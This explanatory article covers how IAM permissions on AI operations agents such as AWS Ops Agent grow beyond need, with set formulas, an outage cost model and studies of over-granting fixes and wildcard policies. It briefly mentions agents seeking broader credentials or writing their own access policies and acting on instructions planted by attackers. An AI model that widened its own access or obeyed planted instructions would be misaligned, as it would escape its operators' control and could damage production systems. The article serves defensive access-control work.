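# How overbroad permissions accumulate on operations agent identities

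## What an operations agent's identity is and how it gets permissions

An operations agent is an AI system that runs, diagnoses or changes production infrastructure (the live servers, databases and networks behind a service) by calling tools and cloud interfaces. Like a human engineer, it needs an account, role or token to work under, which is called its identity. The cloud provider checks every request against this identity and records the identity in the log. The identity's permissions limit what the agent can do, whether a request comes from a sound plan, a misreading of the situation or an instruction an attacker planted in a file. These permissions tend to grow beyond what the agent's tasks require, a process called permission drift.

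AWS Ops Agent, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) sold as AWS DevOps Agent until late 2026, is a current example of such a system. It usually starts work in response to an alarm or a support ticket, comparing telemetry, code and recent deployments to find the root cause. It then produces what AWS calls a mitigation plan, with steps to fix the fault, check the fix and undo it if necessary. AWS says the agent may recommend rolling back a code change if a database begins to refuse requests afterward, or raising a function's concurrency limit if the function reaches it. Between incidents, the agent reviews code before deployment, answers engineers' questions about their systems and searches past incidents for missing alarms.

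The agent could only read what was in a customer's AWS account until 25 August 2026, when it gained its first actions that make changes, according to the product's change log, AWS's *What's new*. The log notes that these actions are off by default. Three days later, Takayama (2026) tested them on a demonstration network with a broken internet connection, as described in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*. The agent found the fault and proposed adding a missing network route, then added it after Takayama pressed a button marked Approve.

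### From role to logged request

AWS Identity and Access Management (IAM) controls what each identity may do. In IAM, the agent's identity is a role, an identity that has no password and that a trusted party takes on for a limited time. Making a request under a role takes five steps.

1. A trust policy on the role names who may take it on. For the role that Ops Agent investigates with, AWS lists the agent's own service as the trusted party, with conditions on the account and resource behind the call.
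2. Policies, which are written rules that allow or deny actions on resources, give the role its permissions. In the additional accounts that a customer connects to the agent, AWS combines a policy that it maintains itself with an inline policy, one that belongs to that single role.
3. When there is work to do, the agent's service assumes the role and receives temporary credentials. These cannot exceed the role's permissions, and a session policy, an extra rule that comes with the request for credentials, can narrow them further.
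4. The agent sends its request with those credentials, and IAM allows or refuses it.
5. CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, records the request. AWS lists what an entry contains about its origin, including whether temporary role credentials were behind it, though tracing the entry back to a person can be harder.

The permissions of the engineer who talks to the agent are separate from the agent's own. AWS's *DevOps Agent IAM permissions* distinguishes the actions that let a user open a chat or approve a plan from the permissions the agent uses to investigate, so a user can ask a question without having the access needed to answer it.

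A policy can be very short. This one is adapted from an example in AWS's documentation for the agent:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [{
    "Effect": "Allow",
    "Action": "lambda:GetFunction",
    "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111122223333:function:production-*"
  }]
}
```

*Permissions on the Loose* (Yeboah-Duako and Datta, 2026) lists four parts of a policy statement: an identity, a resource, one or more actions and an effect. The effect here is to allow. The action is reading the details of a function on Lambda, AWS's service for running small programs without managing a server. The resource is every function in one account and region whose name begins with "production-". The asterisk is a wildcard, which lets one pattern match many names. The text doesn't name an identity because a policy of this type applies to whichever role it is attached to. Attaching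 it to the agent's role is one grant, and it is a standing grant if it stays in force until someone removes it.

### How IAM decides a request

In IAM, no identity except the account's root user can do anything until a policy allows it, and an explicit deny overrides an explicit allow, as AWS (2025) explains. Permissions from different policies add up. If one policy lets the role read functions and another lets it read storage, the role can do both, regardless of which policy came first or who wrote it.

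A permission limit is a policy that caps what other policies can grant and gives no access of its own. In AWS, a permissions boundary caps a single user or role, a service control policy applies across accounts in an organisation, and a session policy caps a single session. The identity has only the permissions that its own policies and all the limits allow, which AWS's *Policy evaluation logic* calls the intersection of the policy types.

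Let $A_1, \dots, A_n$ be the sets of requests that the role's policies allow, $L_1, \dots, L_m$ the sets that the limits leave open, and $D$ the set that any policy explicitly denies. The role can then make the requests in

$$E = \big((A_1 \cup \dots \cup A_n) \cap L_1 \cap \dots \cap L_m\big) \setminus D.$$

Some resources, such as storage buckets, have their own policies, which can also grant access. AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* warns that permissions boundaries do not restrict these policies.

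Suppose an agent's role has a policy that allows every storage action, a boundary that allows only reading, and another policy that denies all access to the payroll bucket. The agent can read every bucket except payroll and cannot delete anything. If an engineer attaches a policy that allows deletion, nothing changes, because the boundary still blocks it. If someone later removes the boundary, the deletion permission takes effect immediately, perhaps long after everyone has forgotten it was granted.

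The formula also explains why access is easier to add than to remove. A new allow can only enlarge $E$ or leave it unchanged, so requests that already worked still work. The engineer adding it needs to know about only one failed request. IAM returns an access-denied error when no policy allows a request or a policy forbids it, and the error normally includes the identity, action and resource. Retrying the request shows within moments whether the change worked.

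If an engineer removes policy $A_k$, the role loses whatever $A_k$ allowed that no other policy allows. To do this safely, the engineer has to know every task that depends on the lost permissions, including rare ones such as a yearly database recovery. The engineer also has to read the remaining policies, because the role keeps any permission that another policy also grants. If the engineer removes a permission the agent needs, the mistake may stay hidden until the next outage, when the agent fails. Unused permissions don't produce error messages that would alert engineers to them.

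AWS warns in its security guidance for agents that developers are likely to add permissions as an agent gains tools and leave the unused ones in place, until a role that began as read-only can write and delete across several services. AWS gives no figures, but one would expect this pattern when removing a permission is riskier for the person making the change than adding one.

### Granted, required and used permissions

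The standard for judging such growth is the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with only the privileges the job needs. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder proposed it as a design principle in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Their main reason was to limit the damage from an accident or error, so the principle is relevant even to an agent that no one has attacked.

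Three sets make the principle precise. The granted set $G$ contains everything the identity may do; for a role, it is the set $E$ above before any session policy narrows it. The required set $R$ contains what the identity's tasks need. The used set $U$ contains what the logs show the identity has done. Excess permissions are the granted ones that no task requires:

$$\text{excess} = G \setminus R.$$

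Least privilege requires this set to be empty, and permission drift is its growth over time. Each member of these sets can be treated as a pair of an action and a resource. Changing the resource in the policy above from "production-*" to "*" adds no new action, but it lets the agent read every function in every region of the account.

Yeboah-Duako and Datta use the same difference to measure excess in ordinary serverless applications, which are collections of small cloud functions and not AI agents. In one example, a task-management program has five functions and one database table. All five functions share a policy with six permissions (query, scan, read, add, update and delete), but each function needs only one, so five of its six permissions, or 83.3%, are excess. The function that lists tasks, for instance, only needs to scan the table but can also delete records from it.

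They could calculate this because they had the source code. Their tool, PrivLess, reads each function's code without running it, extracts the calls to cloud services and looks up the minimum permission each call needs. The resulting estimate of $R$ does not depend on the program's past activity.

Many tools work from $U$ instead. AWS's IAM Access Analyzer, for example, can draft a policy from the access it finds in CloudTrail logs, and AWS recommends it as a starting point for agent roles. Logs are easy to get, and $U$ is often the best available evidence of $R$, but it can include permissions the agent doesn't need and omit ones it does.

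A permission set based on logged activity can leave out permissions the agent needs. CloudTrail's built-in event history goes back only 90 days, so a permission used for a yearly failover will look unused for most of the year. The history also covers only management events, so it omits actions such as reads of individual stored objects. A customer can keep longer and fuller logs, but even those can't show which new permissions the agent will need in a future incident.

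$U$, the set of used permissions, can also be too large. If an agent lists every storage bucket while looking for a network fault, the permission to list them enters $U$ whether or not the diagnosis needed it. So does any permission the agent used by mistake or because of a planted instruction. A policy based on the log will then keep these permissions even if no task required them. $G \setminus U$, the set of unused permissions, therefore overstates the excess when some permissions are needed only rarely, and understates it when the agent has used permissions its tasks didn't require.

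### Why an agent's requirements are hard to list in advance

A reviewer can work out $R$ for a conventional program before it runs by reading the code and finding the calls, though this may be tedious. AWS notes in its guidance that the same analysis of an agent shows which tools are available, but not which ones the agent will call or on what resources.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) traces the problem to the fact that agents don't run a fixed program. Its example is a browser agent asked to comment on a specific issue in GitLab, a code-hosting service. Least privilege would give the agent access to that issue, the right to write in the comment box and nothing else. If the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the right policy changes. Nobody can write either policy until the user states the task.

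We can express this by giving each task $t$ its own set of required permissions, $R_t$. A role that serves many tasks needs the union of these sets, and an operations agent's list of tasks is open-ended. An alarm is also a vaguer assignment than a request to comment on an issue, because the agent is given a symptom and has to find the cause. Even a single $R_t$ can be ambiguous. An agent might diagnose a slow database from its metrics, from its logs or by connecting to it directly, and each method needs different permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues note that the same prompt can produce different outputs on different runs, so watching one run does not show which method the agent will use on the next.

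This uncertainty leads teams to grant broader permissions. AWS's documentation for the agent recommends specific actions over wildcards, but warns that an agent with too narrow a view may miss causes in supporting infrastructure such as networks and data stores. A team that heeds the warning will grant access to systems the agent may never need to inspect.

The uncertainty about which permissions an agent needs shrinks once the agent has chosen an action. When it asks to add a particular route, for example, the permission for that step is obvious. AWS's change-making feature takes advantage of this by issuing temporary credentials after the operator approves an operation. The session policy on those credentials covers only that operation and its resources, and it can allow only actions on a list that AWS supports. In an earlier test, Takayama found that the agent could not change a firewall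 rule because the change was not on the list, even though the role's policy allowed it.

The AWS documentation that Takayama quotes therefore describes the role as a ceiling rather than a standing grant. That is fair for the credentials, which are narrow and expire. But the role's policy stays in force until someone changes it, and AWS's ready-made version, *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, is so broad that nearly all of the narrowing has to happen in the session. Narrowing by session is not always possible. Investigation goes ahead without an approval for each read, so the reading role has to cover whatever the next incident involves. According to AWS's guidance, teams that configure a ready-made coding assistant cannot insert session policies into its calls, so they have to choose a narrow role or set a permission limit before the agent starts.

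Some agents start with excess permissions because they run on an engineer's credentials or a default role. Permissions then grow in four ways. Engineers widen a policy to fix an access-denied error and allow more than the failed request needed. People in a hurry write policies with wildcards, or attach a provider's ready-made policy that contains them. Agents pick broader credentials, ask for more access or write the policies that grant it. Engineers also grant emergency access during an incident and leave it in place afterward.

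## Granting too much to clear an access-denied error

When an agent lacks a permission, it gets stuck at the call that needs it, and an engineer has to change a policy before the agent can go on. Suppose a bad deployment breaks a function on Lambda. An agent that can read the function's settings has found the cause, and its team now wants it to send traffic back to the previous version and check that the errors stop. The repair might go like this:

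1. The agent asks for a list of the function's versions. No policy allows this, so IAM returns an access-denied error with the role, the function and the missing action, `lambda:ListVersionsByFunction`.
2. An engineer adds that one action for that one function and tells the agent to try again.
3. The agent gets the list and tries to redirect traffic, which requires `lambda:UpdateAlias`. IAM refuses, and the engineer adds this action too.
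4. Traffic moves to the old version. To check the result, the agent tries to search the function's logs, which requires `logs:StartQuery`. The engineer adds it, and the agent then fails to fetch the search results because that requires `logs:GetQueryResults`.
5. The engineer has now seen four errors and doesn't know how many more will follow. They attach AdministratorAccess, AWS's ready-made policy that allows every action on every resource, and the agent finishes its check.

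The task needed four new permissions, but the role can now also delete the function, read the payroll bucket and rewrite IAM policies, unless a permission limit or an explicit deny blocks those actions.

The first error could not have shown the engineer every permission the agent was missing. The agent searches the logs only after it has moved the traffic, so IAM could not deny the log search before then. Each narrow fix lets the agent continue only until it needs the next missing permission.

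### Why the broad grant makes sense to the engineer

Attaching the administrator policy can be a sensible choice for the engineer even when it is a bad one for the organisation. Suppose each round of reading the error, editing the policy and rerunning the agent takes $r$ minutes, and the outage costs $v$ per minute. If the engineer expects $n$ more missing permissions, adding them one at a time costs $nrv$. Attaching one broad policy costs $rv$, so it saves $(n-1)rv$. Against this, let $h$ be the expected loss from whatever the agent, or an attacker who controls it, later does with the extra access. If the engineer bears only a share $\beta$ of that loss, the broad policy pays off for them when

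$$(n-1)\,rv > \beta h.$$

It pays off for the organisation only when $(n-1)\,rv > h$.

In an invented example, an engineer expects to need $n = 4$ more permissions, each round takes 10 minutes, the outage costs 100 dollars per minute, and the expected later loss from a broad policy is 20,000 dollars. The broad policy saves three rounds, or 3,000 dollars. If the engineer bears 5% of the later loss, or 1,000 dollars, the engineer comes out ahead while the organisation is 17,000 dollars worse off. The engineer also has to guess $n$, and every new error is a reason to raise the guess.

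There is reason to think that $\beta$ is usually small. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues, who have managed access at several companies, write in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications* (2025) that administrators often change access rules under heavy time pressure to unblock important work. Excess access then tends to go unnoticed until a permission review, a red team (people who test an organisation's defences by attacking them) or a real incident exposes it. By then, the person who made the change may have moved to another team. A denial, by contrast, affects the engineer at once, because the people waiting for the agent complain.

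A denial can also come from a policy layer that the engineer isn't looking at. If a service control policy blocks the request, adding an allow to the role won't unblock it. An engineer who mistakes the denial for a missing permission may add a broad allow, then a broader one, and see the request fail each time. The agent still gains any access those grants allow that no other policy blocks. This could easily have happened in Takayama's firewall test, where the obstacle was AWS's list of supported changes rather than the role's policy.

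### How administrators clear denials

Engineers were granting too much access long before they managed agents. *How do system administrators resolve access-denied issues in the real world?* (Xu and colleagues, 2017) examined how the people who run an organisation's servers dealt with real denials. *From Paranoia to Compliance* (Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues, 2026) puts the 2017 study's sample at 486 cases, some of them from the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange. Xu and colleagues considered a resolution correct if it permitted only the expected access and kept the protection against everything else. An administrator who granted more than that to get past the denial created a security misconfiguration.

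*Improving Logging to Reduce Permission Over-Granting Mistakes*, by Shen, Shan and Zhou, reports that 38.1% of its cases, which came from administrators' forums and mailing lists, ended badly by this standard. Many of the bad fixes switched off a whole layer of protection and opened the file or page to everyone.

The 38.1% is a share of problems that people discussed in public, and the share among all denials may differ. An administrator who finds the exact fix in a minute has no reason to post about it, so the sample probably contains too many hard cases. But someone who opens a directory to everyone and moves on doesn't post either, and it isn't clear which omission matters more.

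Xu and colleagues traced many of the misconfigurations to trial and error. An administrator changes a setting, repeats the request and, if it still fails, changes something else. The only test is whether the original request now works, so a change that opens the whole server passes as well as one that opens a single file. The broader change is also more likely to pass when the administrator has misunderstood the cause. Failed attempts can add unnecessary access too, if the administrator doesn't undo them.

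Xu and colleagues blamed much of the guessing on a lack of useful feedback from software. Shen, Shan and Zhou measured this in Apache's web server, the PostgreSQL database and three file servers. Depending on the program, between 14.1% and 64.7% of the places in the code that refuse access wrote nothing to the log under default settings. The messages that did exist often left out who had made the request or what kind of access it needed. Many PostgreSQL messages, for example, named the table but not which of the 12 kinds of privilege was missing, so an administrator may well grant all of them.

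The same researchers then built SecLog, a tool that finds where such messages are missing or incomplete and adds the relevant details. They gave 32 administrators six real access problems to fix. The participants made 27 insecure fixes with the original messages and one with the improved messages, and the improved messages also reduced the average time to find the cause by 64.2%. This is good evidence that poor messages cause over-granting, at least in programs where the administrator would otherwise have to guess.

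### How Multiview looks for smaller fixes

Better error messages help an administrator understand a denial, but there may still be several ways to fix it. *Multiview* (Shen, Shan and Zhou, 2023) describes a tool that searches through the possible fixes and discards those that grant more access than necessary. It runs its experiments on a copy of the production system, so they don't affect real users.

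1. Multiview switches off the access checks in one component, such as the web server or the file system, and repeats the denied request. If the request still fails, it rules that component out. It then narrows the search in the same way to particular files or directories and to the individual rules that cause the denial.
2. It loosens those rules in different ways. It can put the user in another group, allow more actions on the same resource or write a new rule for the resource in question.
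3. It compares the changes that work and drops those that grant more than another change of the same kind.
4. It lists which other requests would start or stop working after each remaining change, so that the administrator can see the side effects.

The comparison in the third stage uses sets. Let $P(c)$ be the set of all combinations of user, action and resource that a configuration $c$ permits. If $c_1$ and $c_2$ both let the denied request through, $c_1$ is at least as safe as $c_2$ when

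$$P(c_1) \subseteq P(c_2).$$

If a program needs to run a script, for instance, permission to execute it is safer than permission to execute, read and change it.

This order doesn't always produce a single smallest change. In one of the paper's cases, a saleswoman called Alice can't open an internal web page that only administrators may see. Adding her to the administrators' group would also let her open everything else the group can. Allowing the sales group to see the page would give all her sales colleagues access to that one page. Neither set of new permissions contains the other, so Multiview reports both changes, along with other options such as an exception for Alice alone, and someone who knows Alice's job has to choose among them.

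Shen and colleagues reproduced 112 real cases from forums and mailing lists, and the tool Multiview diagnosed 89 of them, each within a minute. Twelve of the 23 failures involved SELinux, a separate Linux security layer that Multiview did not cover. An automated search, like a person, can therefore fail to diagnose a denial from an unexpected layer.

The researchers recruited 11 working professionals and nine graduate students to test whether Multiview's reports help people. Each participant had to fix five problems based on real cases. They used a virtual machine with all the logs and configuration files, and could search the web. For every problem, ten participants had the report and ten did not. A security expert then judged whether each fix was safe.

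| Cause of the denial | Insecure fixes without the report | Insecure fixes with the report |
|---|---|---|
| The user is not in the right Unix group for a file | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The web server lacks permission to pass through a directory | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| The user is not in the right group in the server's configuration | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| The user's internet address is on a blocklist by mistake | 6 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
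| The configuration combines its rules with the wrong logical operator | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Overall, insecure fixes fell from 22 of 50 attempts (44%) to one (2%). The average time to diagnosis fell by 62.0%, even though participants had a report to read.

Participants did worst on a problem in which a student volunteer needed to see this year's applications to a graduate programme. Four participants without the report added the volunteer to the admission officers' group, whose members could also read financial records. Two gave every student access to the applications. Two participants made another mistake, loosening file permissions when the cause was the web server's configuration. Only one participant with the report made an insecure fix, ignoring the list of side effects and adding the volunteer to the officers' group.

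The directory problem suggests that a good error message is not always enough. The log correctly showed that search permission was missing on part of the path, but three participants looked the message up online and copied a command from a forum that gave every user on the machine access to all the directories involved.

Twenty people is a small sample, but a drop from 22 insecure fixes to one is hard to attribute to chance. A bigger reservation is that the researchers made the security context of each problem easy to understand. In practice, an administrator may not know who should see a folder, which makes a list of possible changes less useful.

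The list of side effects also has to include actions that don't appear in past activity. Xiang and colleagues built a similar before-and-after test for web applications and used it on five deployed systems. Replaying old requests from the access logs caught at most 80% of the effects of the changes they had introduced, while generating every combination of user, action and file caught all of them. Likewise, if an engineer widens an agent's role and replays last month's calls, the test will show that the agent still works, but it will miss new powers that the agent has never tried to use.

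### Which of these findings apply to agents

The work by Xu and colleagues and both studies by Shen, Shan and Zhou dealt with human administrators and older systems such as web servers, file systems and databases. None of this research tested agents or cloud IAM. More recent research on the cloud also concerns people. Hashmi's *Mapping Community Responses to Cloud Security Misconfigurations* reports an analysis of more than 251,000 security and privacy posts on Stack Overflow from 2008 to 2024. Authentication and access control were the most common problem across nearly all uses of the cloud. Busch and colleagues found access control among the hardest subjects in 316 posts about securing systems. These counts reflect where people ask for help and don't measure how often they grant too much access, but they suggest that access control hasn't become easy since 2017.

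The incentives should carry over to agents almost unchanged, because an engineer still edits the policy and sees the agent's failures but not its excess access. Operations agents also do much of their work during incidents, when the engineer is under the most pressure to get them working again.

IAM's access-denied errors normally include the details that many of the older programs left out. Better messages helped considerably in the SecLog study, so one would expect fewer blind guesses in the cloud. But even a complete message describes only one request, and Multiview's method also looks for small changes that let one request through. An agent's task is a series of requests, and fixing each one as narrowly as possible leads to the fourth error and the administrator policy.

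Agents may also run into denials more often than people do. Once an administrator has given the student volunteer access to a folder, the volunteer probably won't need more, since they will open the same folder tomorrow. An agent may investigate the same fault differently each time, so a policy that was sufficient for the first investigation can fail in the second. Each investigation can call many services, any of which may deny access. An engineer who has seen this happen a few times will expect a large $n$ and may skip the narrow fixes altogether.

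A more basic difference is that the agent may have had no good reason to make the call. The studies of administrators covered legitimate users whom a system had refused by mistake, so their access clearly needed to be restored. An agent may instead have misread the fault or followed an instruction planted by an attacker. The refusal is then correct, but the access-denied error looks the same. An engineer who treats every denial as something to repair will grant permissions that no task requires, even if each grant is as narrow as possible.

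An alarm can start an agent at three in the morning, and the agent can keep retrying until the person on call responds. That person may not know the affected system well enough to judge whether the access request makes sense.

Some differences between agents and people should make narrow grants easier. An agent can repeat a task without getting tired or annoyed, so each round takes less effort. A team can run it through likely faults in a test account and collect the missing permissions before a real incident. An agent that can't read the logs may also find the answer in the metrics, so nobody has to change the policy. Whether agents have more or less excess permission than the human figures suggest depends on how these effects balance, and the 38.1% shouldn't be used as an estimate for agents.

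### When a broad grant is the right choice

An organisation can have good reason to accept a broad grant during an outage. If customers can't use a hospital's booking system, a further half-hour of adding permissions one by one may do more harm than a short period of excess access. The expected loss $h$ also depends on how long the access lasts. Suppose it grows by $\lambda$ per hour, so that after $T$ hours $h = \lambda T$. The broad grant is then worthwhile for the organisation as long as

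$$T < \frac{(n-1)\,rv}{\lambda}.$$

In the example above, the grant saved 3,000 dollars. If the extra access adds 2 dollars per hour to the expected loss, removing it after two hours costs the organisation 4 dollars, and the engineer made the right decision. After 1,500 hours, or about two months, the expected loss equals the saving. It reaches 20,000 dollars, the loss that made the same grant a bad idea, after almost 14 months.

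A broad grant can help the engineer write a better policy. It lets the agent complete the task without access-denied errors. The engineer can then find most of the permissions for the policy in the agent's logged calls, instead of discovering them one error at a time, but still has to check them against what the task requires.

Assuming a constant hourly risk understates the danger of the broad grant, though. An agent is most likely to do damage while it is changing things, and during an outage it may be acting on a wrong diagnosis. With administrator access, the role's own policies no longer stop the agent from deleting the wrong database. A team can avoid some of this risk by widening only the agent's read access, or by having an engineer who already holds administrator rights make the change by hand.

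Even then, the broad grant is justified only if someone removes it soon afterward. The engineer should decide who will remove it, and when, before attaching the policy, because once the agent is working again, nobody will see an error and remember to do it.

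## Wildcards and provider-written policies

AdministratorAccess, the policy the engineer attached in the earlier repair, allows the action `*` on the resource `*`, which means every action on every resource in the account. Engineers also put narrower wildcards into everyday policies, because a pattern is quicker to write than a list of names.

A wildcard can stand for actions or resources, so a policy can be narrow in one and broad in the other. Yeboah-Duako and Datta distinguish three widths. The examples below use S3, AWS's file storage service, and DynamoDB, one of its databases.

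| Width | In the list of actions | In the list of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix | `dynamodb:Get*` allows every DynamoDB action whose name begins with "Get" | `table/app-*` covers every table whose name begins with "app-" |
| Service | `s3:*` allows every S3 action | `table/*` covers every DynamoDB table in the account and region |
| Full | `*` allows every action of every service | `*` covers every resource in the account |

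A resource wildcard covers only the resources that the listed actions apply to. If a policy allows `s3:GetObject` on `*`, the role can read every stored file but can't query a database.

Prefix wildcards can be riskier than they look because they group actions by name. For example, `secretsmanager:Get*` includes the action that returns a stored password, though an engineer may assume that "Get" actions only read harmless data.

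### Counting what s3:* adds

Suppose an agent has to read deployment reports from one S3 bucket, which is a container for stored files. It needs `s3:GetObject` on that bucket's contents. The engineer instead writes this statement:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": "s3:*",
  "Resource": "*"
}
```

Yeboah-Duako and Datta put the number of S3 actions at 106, so the agent gains 105 actions it doesn't need. With them it can delete the reports or the bucket, or make the bucket's contents public.

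The resource wildcard then extends all 106 actions to every other bucket. Suppose the account has 40 buckets, and count each bucket with its contents as one resource. If every action applied to every bucket, which is a simplification, the agent would have

$$|G| = 106 \times 40 = 4{,}240$$

pairs of an action and a resource, and 4,239 of them would be excess.

Narrowing only the action to `s3:GetObject` leaves 40 pairs, 39 of them excess, and the agent can still read the payroll bucket. Narrowing only the resource leaves 106 pairs, 105 of them excess, and the agent can no longer access the payroll bucket but can still destroy the deployment reports. The number of excess permissions is therefore a poor guide to how much harm they could do.

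The count also depends on which list of actions is used. Yeboah-Duako and Datta use 229 S3 actions in their case studies, instead of the 106 used here, which would raise the total to 9,160 pairs.

### Access that grows without a new grant

IAM matches a wildcard against the requested action each time a request arrives, so a role with `s3:*` can use a new S3 action as soon as AWS adds it. A resource wildcard likewise covers a bucket that another team creates next year, even if that team doesn't know the agent exists.

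The agent in the example has $a(t) \times b(t)$ action-bucket pairs, where $a(t)$ is the number of S3 actions at time $t$ and $b(t)$ is the number of buckets. If AWS adds four actions and the company creates 20 buckets, the total rises from 4,240 to 6,600 without anyone editing the policy.

Cloud providers add permissions quickly. Microsoft's *2023 State of Cloud Permissions Risks Report* counted more than 40,000 across AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Microsoft's *2024 State of Multicloud Security Report* counted 51,000, an increase of 22% in a year. A role with the full wildcard gains every permission its provider adds, while a service wildcard limits this to permissions for that service.

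A policy that lists its actions by name doesn't grow in this way, though it can still become too broad. Yeboah-Duako and Datta point out that providers sometimes introduce narrower permissions for an existing service. The agent's task may then need only one of these, while its policy still grants the old, broader one.

Access can also grow through managed policies, which the provider writes and maintains for common uses. AWS warns that these policies may not follow least privilege for a particular customer because they have to suit all customers. A customer can't edit them, and when AWS changes one, the change applies to every identity it is attached to.

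In December 2021, AWS made such a change by mistake to AWSSupportServiceRolePolicy, the managed policy that sets permissions for the role its automated support systems use. AWS (2021) reported that the policy included `s3:GetObject`, the permission to read stored files, from 23:48 UTC on 21 December until 08:23 the next morning. Customers had not granted this permission. AWS creates the support role automatically with every account, according to JupiterOne's *Understanding Suspicious Updates to AWS Managed Policies*.

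According to AWS, nobody used or could have used the permission during those eight and a half hours, because only a small set of support systems could take on the role and those systems had no means of reading stored files. An operations agent would not have the same protection if a managed policy on its role mistakenly gained a permission. Many agents can run arbitrary cloud commands, so they could use the new permission as soon as it appeared.

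AWS also expands this policy on purpose. Its change log lists 145 new permissions on 8 December 2025 and another 105 on 29 January 2026, all to help with customers' support problems. AWS could likewise expand the managed policy it maintains for Ops Agent in a customer's additional accounts. Updating that policy when AWS adds a feature to the agent would let the feature work without any effort by the customer, but the customer wouldn't review the added access first.

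A customer can avoid this by writing its own policy, as AWS recommends, but a new feature may then fail until someone adds the permission. A permission limit that lists allowed actions by name also blocks actions added later, but a limit that contains `s3:*` lets new S3 actions through.

### Why engineers use wildcards

An auditor wrote on Reddit that nearly every role in a company had `s3:*` and AdministratorAccess, and blamed laziness. Most of the 125 comments disagreed. AWS Fundamentals' *Your IAM Wildcards Are a Tooling Problem*, a blog post by an engineer who has used AWS for years, collects the commenters' reasons.

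Many commenters complained about discovering missing permissions one at a time. One said each attempt took 10 minutes and refused to spend a day on 30 of them. These delays give engineers an incentive to grant too much before the program has ever worked, the same incentive they have after an access-denied error.

A single operation can also need permissions that aren't obvious from its name. In the bucket example, `s3:GetObject` is enough if the report exists. If the report is missing, S3 returns an access-denied error instead of "not found" unless the agent also has permission to list the bucket. If the company encrypts the bucket with its own key, the agent also needs `kms:Decrypt` from AWS's key management service.

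An engineer who responds by granting `s3:*` adds the listing permission but not the decryption permission, which belongs to another service. The next read still fails, and granting the full wildcard becomes more tempting.

One commenter noted that a policy generated from a test account's logs also contains the names of test resources, which someone has to replace before the policy is used in production.

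Some companies have a central security team write every policy to prevent broad ones, but commenters said this had made their policies broader. When each policy needs a ticket and a two-day wait, developers combine ten narrow requests into one. The central team also gets blamed if a role doesn't work, so it has a reason to add permissions that might be needed.

Others mentioned AWS's size limits. A policy that a customer writes and attaches to several roles can have at most 6,144 characters, so a long list of exact names may not fit. But the blog's author had never reached the limit in more than eight years, which suggests that few wildcards are used because of it.

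We can't tell from the thread how common each reason is, and people tend to describe their own shortcuts sympathetically, but the complaints about hidden permissions and slow approvals are specific enough to take seriously. AWS Fundamentals recommends putting each environment and team in its own account, so that a wildcard covers fewer resources. In an account with one bucket, the example policy would give the agent 106 pairs instead of 4,240.

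### How PrivLess measures excess

Yeboah-Duako and Datta used their tool PrivLess to measure how much excess access real policies grant. In October 2025 they collected 3,363 serverless applications from public GitHub repositories with at least 10 stars. Of these, 2,244 ran on AWS and used a programming language that PrivLess supports, but only 886 of those had at least one function covered by a declared IAM policy. The analysis failed on 97, leaving 789 applications with 1,293 functions.

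PrivLess estimates what each function needs in four steps.

1. It builds a table of the permission that each AWS call requires. Five methods, such as matching names and searching documentation, propose permissions, and a weighted vote decides between them. A sixth method uses AWS's managed policies to check whether a proposed link between two services is plausible.
2. It follows the code from each function's starting point and records every call to AWS with its parameters. Reading a file normally requires `s3:GetObject`, for instance, but reading a specified older version requires `s3:GetObjectVersion`.
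3. It removes any inferred permission that the developer didn't grant. Yeboah-Duako and Datta assume that the developer's policy works, so a permission outside it can't be necessary.
4. It restores granted permissions that it may have missed. The function must already use the same service, and the kind of access, such as reading or writing, must match its other calls. PrivLess must also not have inferred the permission for another function in the application. If it had, it would probably have detected the permission here too.

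Let $G_f$ be the permissions granted to function $f$, with wildcards expanded, and $R_f$ those inferred in the second step. The final estimate is

$$R_f^* = (R_f \cap G_f) \cup \{p \in G_f \setminus R_f : p \text{ meets the conditions in step 4}\}.$$

The application's excess consists of the permissions that at least one function has and no function needs:

$$\Big(\bigcup_f G_f\Big) \setminus \Big(\bigcup_f R_f^*\Big).$$

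### What PrivLess found

PrivLess found excess permissions in 376 of 789 applications (47.7%). Together, the 789 had 538,390 permissions and needed 1,896, an average of about 683 granted and 2.4 required per application.

In their introduction, Yeboah-Duako and Datta instead give averages of 418.75 permissions granted and 1.55 required per application. These can't be averages over the 789 applications if the totals are correct. Dividing the totals by the 1,293 functions gives 416.4 and 1.47, so the introduction's figures may be averages per function from a slightly different run.

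The typical (median) application had nine permissions and needed one. Both averages are high because of the 184 applications with wildcards in their actions, which held 98% of all granted permissions.

| Applications | Number | Average permissions granted | Possible reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action wildcards | 605 | 14.72 | 61.78% |
| Action wildcards | 184 | 2,877.62 | 98.69% |
| One policy shared by all functions | 699 | 738.89 | 73.97% |
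| Separate policies for functions | 52 | 23.23 | 41.35% |
| Both shared and separate policies | 19 | 1,089.47 | 88.20% |

Resource wildcards were much more common than action wildcards. They appeared in 630 applications, and in 354 of these at least one policy covered every resource. Of the 166 applications with both kinds of wildcard, 114 had the most common combination, all actions of a service on all resources, as in the bucket example. Seven allowed every action on every resource.

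In one case study, a restaurant ordering application got 517 of its 570 permissions from a single wildcard for CodeDeploy, AWS's deployment service. The deployment system needed CodeDeploy, but the application's own functions never called it. In another, a photo application gave each of its 18 functions seven permissions for image recognition, and PrivLess found no code that used them.

Some of the unneeded permissions are dangerous. Twelve applications could disable audit logs or delete alarms, and none needed to. Another 93 could take steps that lead to further permissions, but only 19 applications needed to.

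### The overprivilege ratio

Yeboah-Duako and Datta summarise the effect of wildcards with an overprivilege ratio. It averages 799 for applications with action wildcards, 274 times the average for the others, which must therefore be about 2.9. The paper has no formal definition of the ratio, but the case studies add up the permissions granted to every function and divide by the number of different permissions that the whole application needs:

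$$\text{ratio} = \frac{\sum_f |G_f|}{\big|\bigcup_f R_f^*\big|}.$$

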